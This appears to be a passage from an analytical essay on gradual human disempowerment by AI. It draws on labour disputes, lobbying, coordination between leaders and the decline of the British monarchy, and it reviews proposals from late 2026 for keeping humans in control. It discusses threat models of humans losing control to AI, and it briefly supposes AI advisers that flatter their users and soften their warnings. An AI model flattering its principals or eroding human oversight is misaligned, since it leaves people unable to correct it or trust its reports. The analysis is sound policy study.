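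An older agreement on the same docks has lasted much longer. Since 1960, shippers have paid dockworkers a royalty on container cargo to make up for the jobs that containers eliminated. Employers later capped the tonnage and kept half of the royalties above the cap, until the new contract restored them in full. People can therefore keep benefiting for decades from a concession they won before machines took most of the work. However, the remaining dockworkers could still close the ports, and their threat to strike restored the royalty. A union whose members had all lost their jobs could not have made that threat.

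Hyundai's workers in South Korea are less sheltered, because the company can build cars elsewhere. It owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid robot, and plans to use the robot in its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and gradually in other plants. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the Korean union planned to use a strike to win job protections against the robots. Its members then stopped work for 60 hours, including their first full-day strike in ten years. The company lost production of about 55,200 vehicles as a result, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

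The strikes won workers a lot of money but little control over the robots. By the union's estimate, the deal was worth 40.8 million won, or nearly $30,000, to each member that year. Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers by 2028, equal to about 1.3% of the union's membership (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*). On automation, it promised to share information about new projects and to discuss jobs further when it launches new businesses. The union accepted that robots were essential to the company's survival, and 61.5% of the members who voted approved the deal. They may have preferred the money. But their leverage will shrink as robots enter the Korean plants, so a written limit in 2026 would have been worth more to them than a promise of talks in 2028.

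Workers who cannot stop a port or a factory have to rely on the law. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company began using AI to collect map data and dismissed an employee who had done that work. It argued that the switch to AI was a major change in circumstances, which Chinese law accepts as a ground for dismissal. The arbitrators ruled that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not make the employee bear the consequences.

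He won although his employer no longer needed him, which counts against the view that only leverage protects people. But the ruling makes replacing people more expensive without stopping it. A Chinese employer that dismisses someone unlawfully usually owes two months' pay for each year of service. An employee of fifteen years would get thirty months' pay, which the employer would recover in two and a half years if the replacement machine cost almost nothing.

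A legislature can go further. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from conducting psychotherapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists cannot bring a state to a halt by striking, so the law came much more from lobbying and public concern than from any strike.

### How one institution can weaken another

Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion influences both. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but argue that the same connections can work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. If machines made some companies far richer while most people earned less, these companies would have more to spend on politics and their opponents less.

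Some of this spending has begun. In August 2025 AI investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Rich companies can therefore fund both sides of the argument, but the public then depends on some of them wanting regulation.

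Using one institution to repair another can also shift the burden onto the first. Suppose that wages collapse and the government taxes the machines' owners to pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but people who used to fund the state would now live on its money. Kulveit and colleagues stress that citizens would lose their economic hold over the government and that the government would also gain one over them. A minister could threaten to cut protesters' payments. A mistake in the benefit program, like the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme, could affect almost the whole population.

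In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests a way to reduce this dependence. The government would tax AI and give everybody money that they would be legally required to invest. They could spend only the yearly return, so the income would continue without a new decision each year. Ministers can cut a benefit in an ordinary budget, but to take away people's investments they would have to confiscate property openly. The investments would still depend on courts and officials for protection, as all property does.

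A small calculation shows what Jedlička and Kulveit disagree about. Say that machines cost people 10 points of economic influence. Each point lost there costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence lost costs them *b* more points of economic influence. As long as *ab* is between −1 and 1, the total economic loss settles at

10 / (1 − *ab*).

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points of economic influence makes people lose 8 points of political influence, which makes them lose another 4 points of economic influence, and so on until their economic loss totals about 17 points. But if people respond to an economic loss by taking firmer control of their government, *a* is negative. With *a* at −0.8, they gain 8 points of political influence, recover 4 points of economic influence, and end up with an economic loss of only about 7 points. If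 *a* and *b* are both positive and their product reaches 1, the losses keep growing without limit.

The numbers are invented, but history has examples of feedback in both directions. During the Depression of the 1930s, American voters elected a government that gave unions legal protection and created old-age pensions. In Germany, the same slump helped to bring in a dictatorship that abolished free unions and elections. Both countries still needed their workers, so that need did not determine the direction of the feedback.

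Kulveit and colleagues propose limits, such as laws that require human oversight and taxes on income from AI, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more income a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and the rule will achieve much less if other countries do not adopt it. The dockworkers' contract supports the point about incentives, since it bans full automation but leaves employers free to buy more semi-automated cranes.

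### Why leaders might fail to coordinate

Davidson accepts that most people might lose power to a small group of owners, executives and officials. He doubts that this group would lose its power too if AI did what its users wanted. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they would learn well in advance that competition was about to take away their control, and they would have a strong interest in stopping it. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses control, even though engineers have solved the alignment problem, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

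He thinks the leaders would probably be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats. Suppose two countries decide every year whether to keep human checks on their AI. If both keep them, each gets 3 points a year, and if both drop them, each gets 1. If only one drops them, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A country that cheats gains 2 points in the first year, but its rival then drops its checks too, and the cheater gets 2 points less in every later year than if both had kept them. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if each country values next year at least half as much as this year.

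The agreement is more fragile if cheating is hard to detect. If cheating took three years to discover, the agreement would hold only if the countries valued each year at least 79% as much as the one before. If a three-year lead were enough to win outright, no degree of patience would make cooperation worthwhile, because the loser could never retaliate. Davidson himself raises a similar difficulty, which is that a country would need to have its own AI inspect a rival's training data and code before trusting the rival's AI, and the rival would refuse for fear of giving away its secrets.

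David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks that leaders could fail even if they understood the danger. Countries that would all gain from an agreement may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains, since no split is obviously correct. Leaders may also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then acts without human control. For someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, a loss in a hundred years matters about 0.6% as much as the same loss today. Leaders who took such bargains would gain power now, which would put pressure on more patient leaders to do the same.

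David Duvenaud questions whether leaders would listen, since they regularly appoint bad human advisers. Davidson, arguing against himself, adds that AI companies might sell advisers that flatter their users because people prefer them. He doubts that flattery would suppress every warning, partly because the companies' own employees would want the truth. But he concedes that advisers might warn less clearly about a slow loss of influence than about a threat to people's lives.

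Kulveit disputes that a few dozen people control states and large companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation. The board might soon replace a chief executive who gave up profits to keep human managers. An adviser could tell her exactly what was happening, but that would not give her the power to stop it.

The nuclear arms race is a fair test of Davidson's optimism, because few people made the decisions and all of them knew what a war would do. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, yet the world's stock of warheads grew until it peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, helped by treaties that let each side inspect the other. Leaders did coordinate, but only after taking enormous risks for decades, and they did not have to control a technology that was gradually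 taking over their own jobs.

Even if Davidson is right, a deal among a few dozen leaders could keep humans in control of their machines while leaving nearly everyone else with no say.

### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit compares future leaders with a king in whose name Britain still collects taxes. The comparison relies on the monarchy's long loss of power. In the thirteenth century, when officials collected customs duties for the Crown, the king had a large say in setting them and could spend the money. Duvenaud raised the same decline with Wiblin, asking how kings who began with absolute power became figureheads.

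One commenter on Davidson's essay extends the objection that Charles I and James II fell violently, in 1649 and 1688. The commenter argues that after the French executed Louis XVI a century later, British kings had good reason to give way peacefully when Parliament asked for more power. On this reading, the British example resembles a violent takeover in a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest.

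Much of the Crown's loss of power was peaceful and had to do with money, though the objection is right about the decisive moments. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years by using old royal rights to raise revenue, and recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war with the Scots. After 1688 Parliament voted much of the Crown's money for short periods and authorised the army a year at a time, so no king could govern for long without Parliament. In 1760 George III gave up most of the Crown's own income in exchange for £800,000 a year from Parliament. No monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708. William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834, and the ministers he chose instead lasted only a few months.

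The monarchy therefore shows that formal control can outlast effective control by centuries. But Parliament won because it could withhold taxes that the king needed and, once war broke out, could raise an army. A machine that only gave good advice would have neither kind of leverage over a president. It would gain some leverage if the government could no longer collect taxes or command its forces without the machine.

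The example is more worrying for ordinary citizens. Parliament used its control of the king's income to take his power, and a government that paid everyone's income would have the same control over its voters. When Charles I found money elsewhere, he stopped consulting Parliament, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes from machines would do the same to its people's representatives.

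### The commitments of late 2026

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

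Outside auditors could find dangers that a company had missed or hidden, and deadlines make it easy to see which companies have kept their promises. But no law specifically requires companies to meet these deadlines. At most, regulators might treat a broken public promise as deceptive under consumer law. The December and January deadlines also concern safety inside AI companies, so they don't limit the jobs or decisions that other firms and governments hand to machines.

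The British proposal deals more directly with control. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Nothing in the proposal is enforceable yet. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

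The compact's effect will depend largely on how it defines control. If it required only a human signature, Starbucks in South Korea would have met the standard when its managers approved a campaign without opening the attachments. A stricter text could require governments to keep enough trained people to run essential services by hand, and to test them regularly. At present, the dockworkers' contract restricts machines more firmly than either initiative because it names the equipment employers may not install and provides an arbitrator for disputes.

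Many people want limits on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), from Our World in Data, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. So people have noticed the risk, as the institutional reply predicts. But these polls do not show how much people would give up for slower progress, or whether they would change their vote over it.

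How far such opinions turn into law is also uncertain. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions. Once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's wishes had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on most of those questions, so ordinary people usually got what they wanted. The two groups may agree less often about replacing workers with machines, because affluent people own most of the shares in the companies that would profit.
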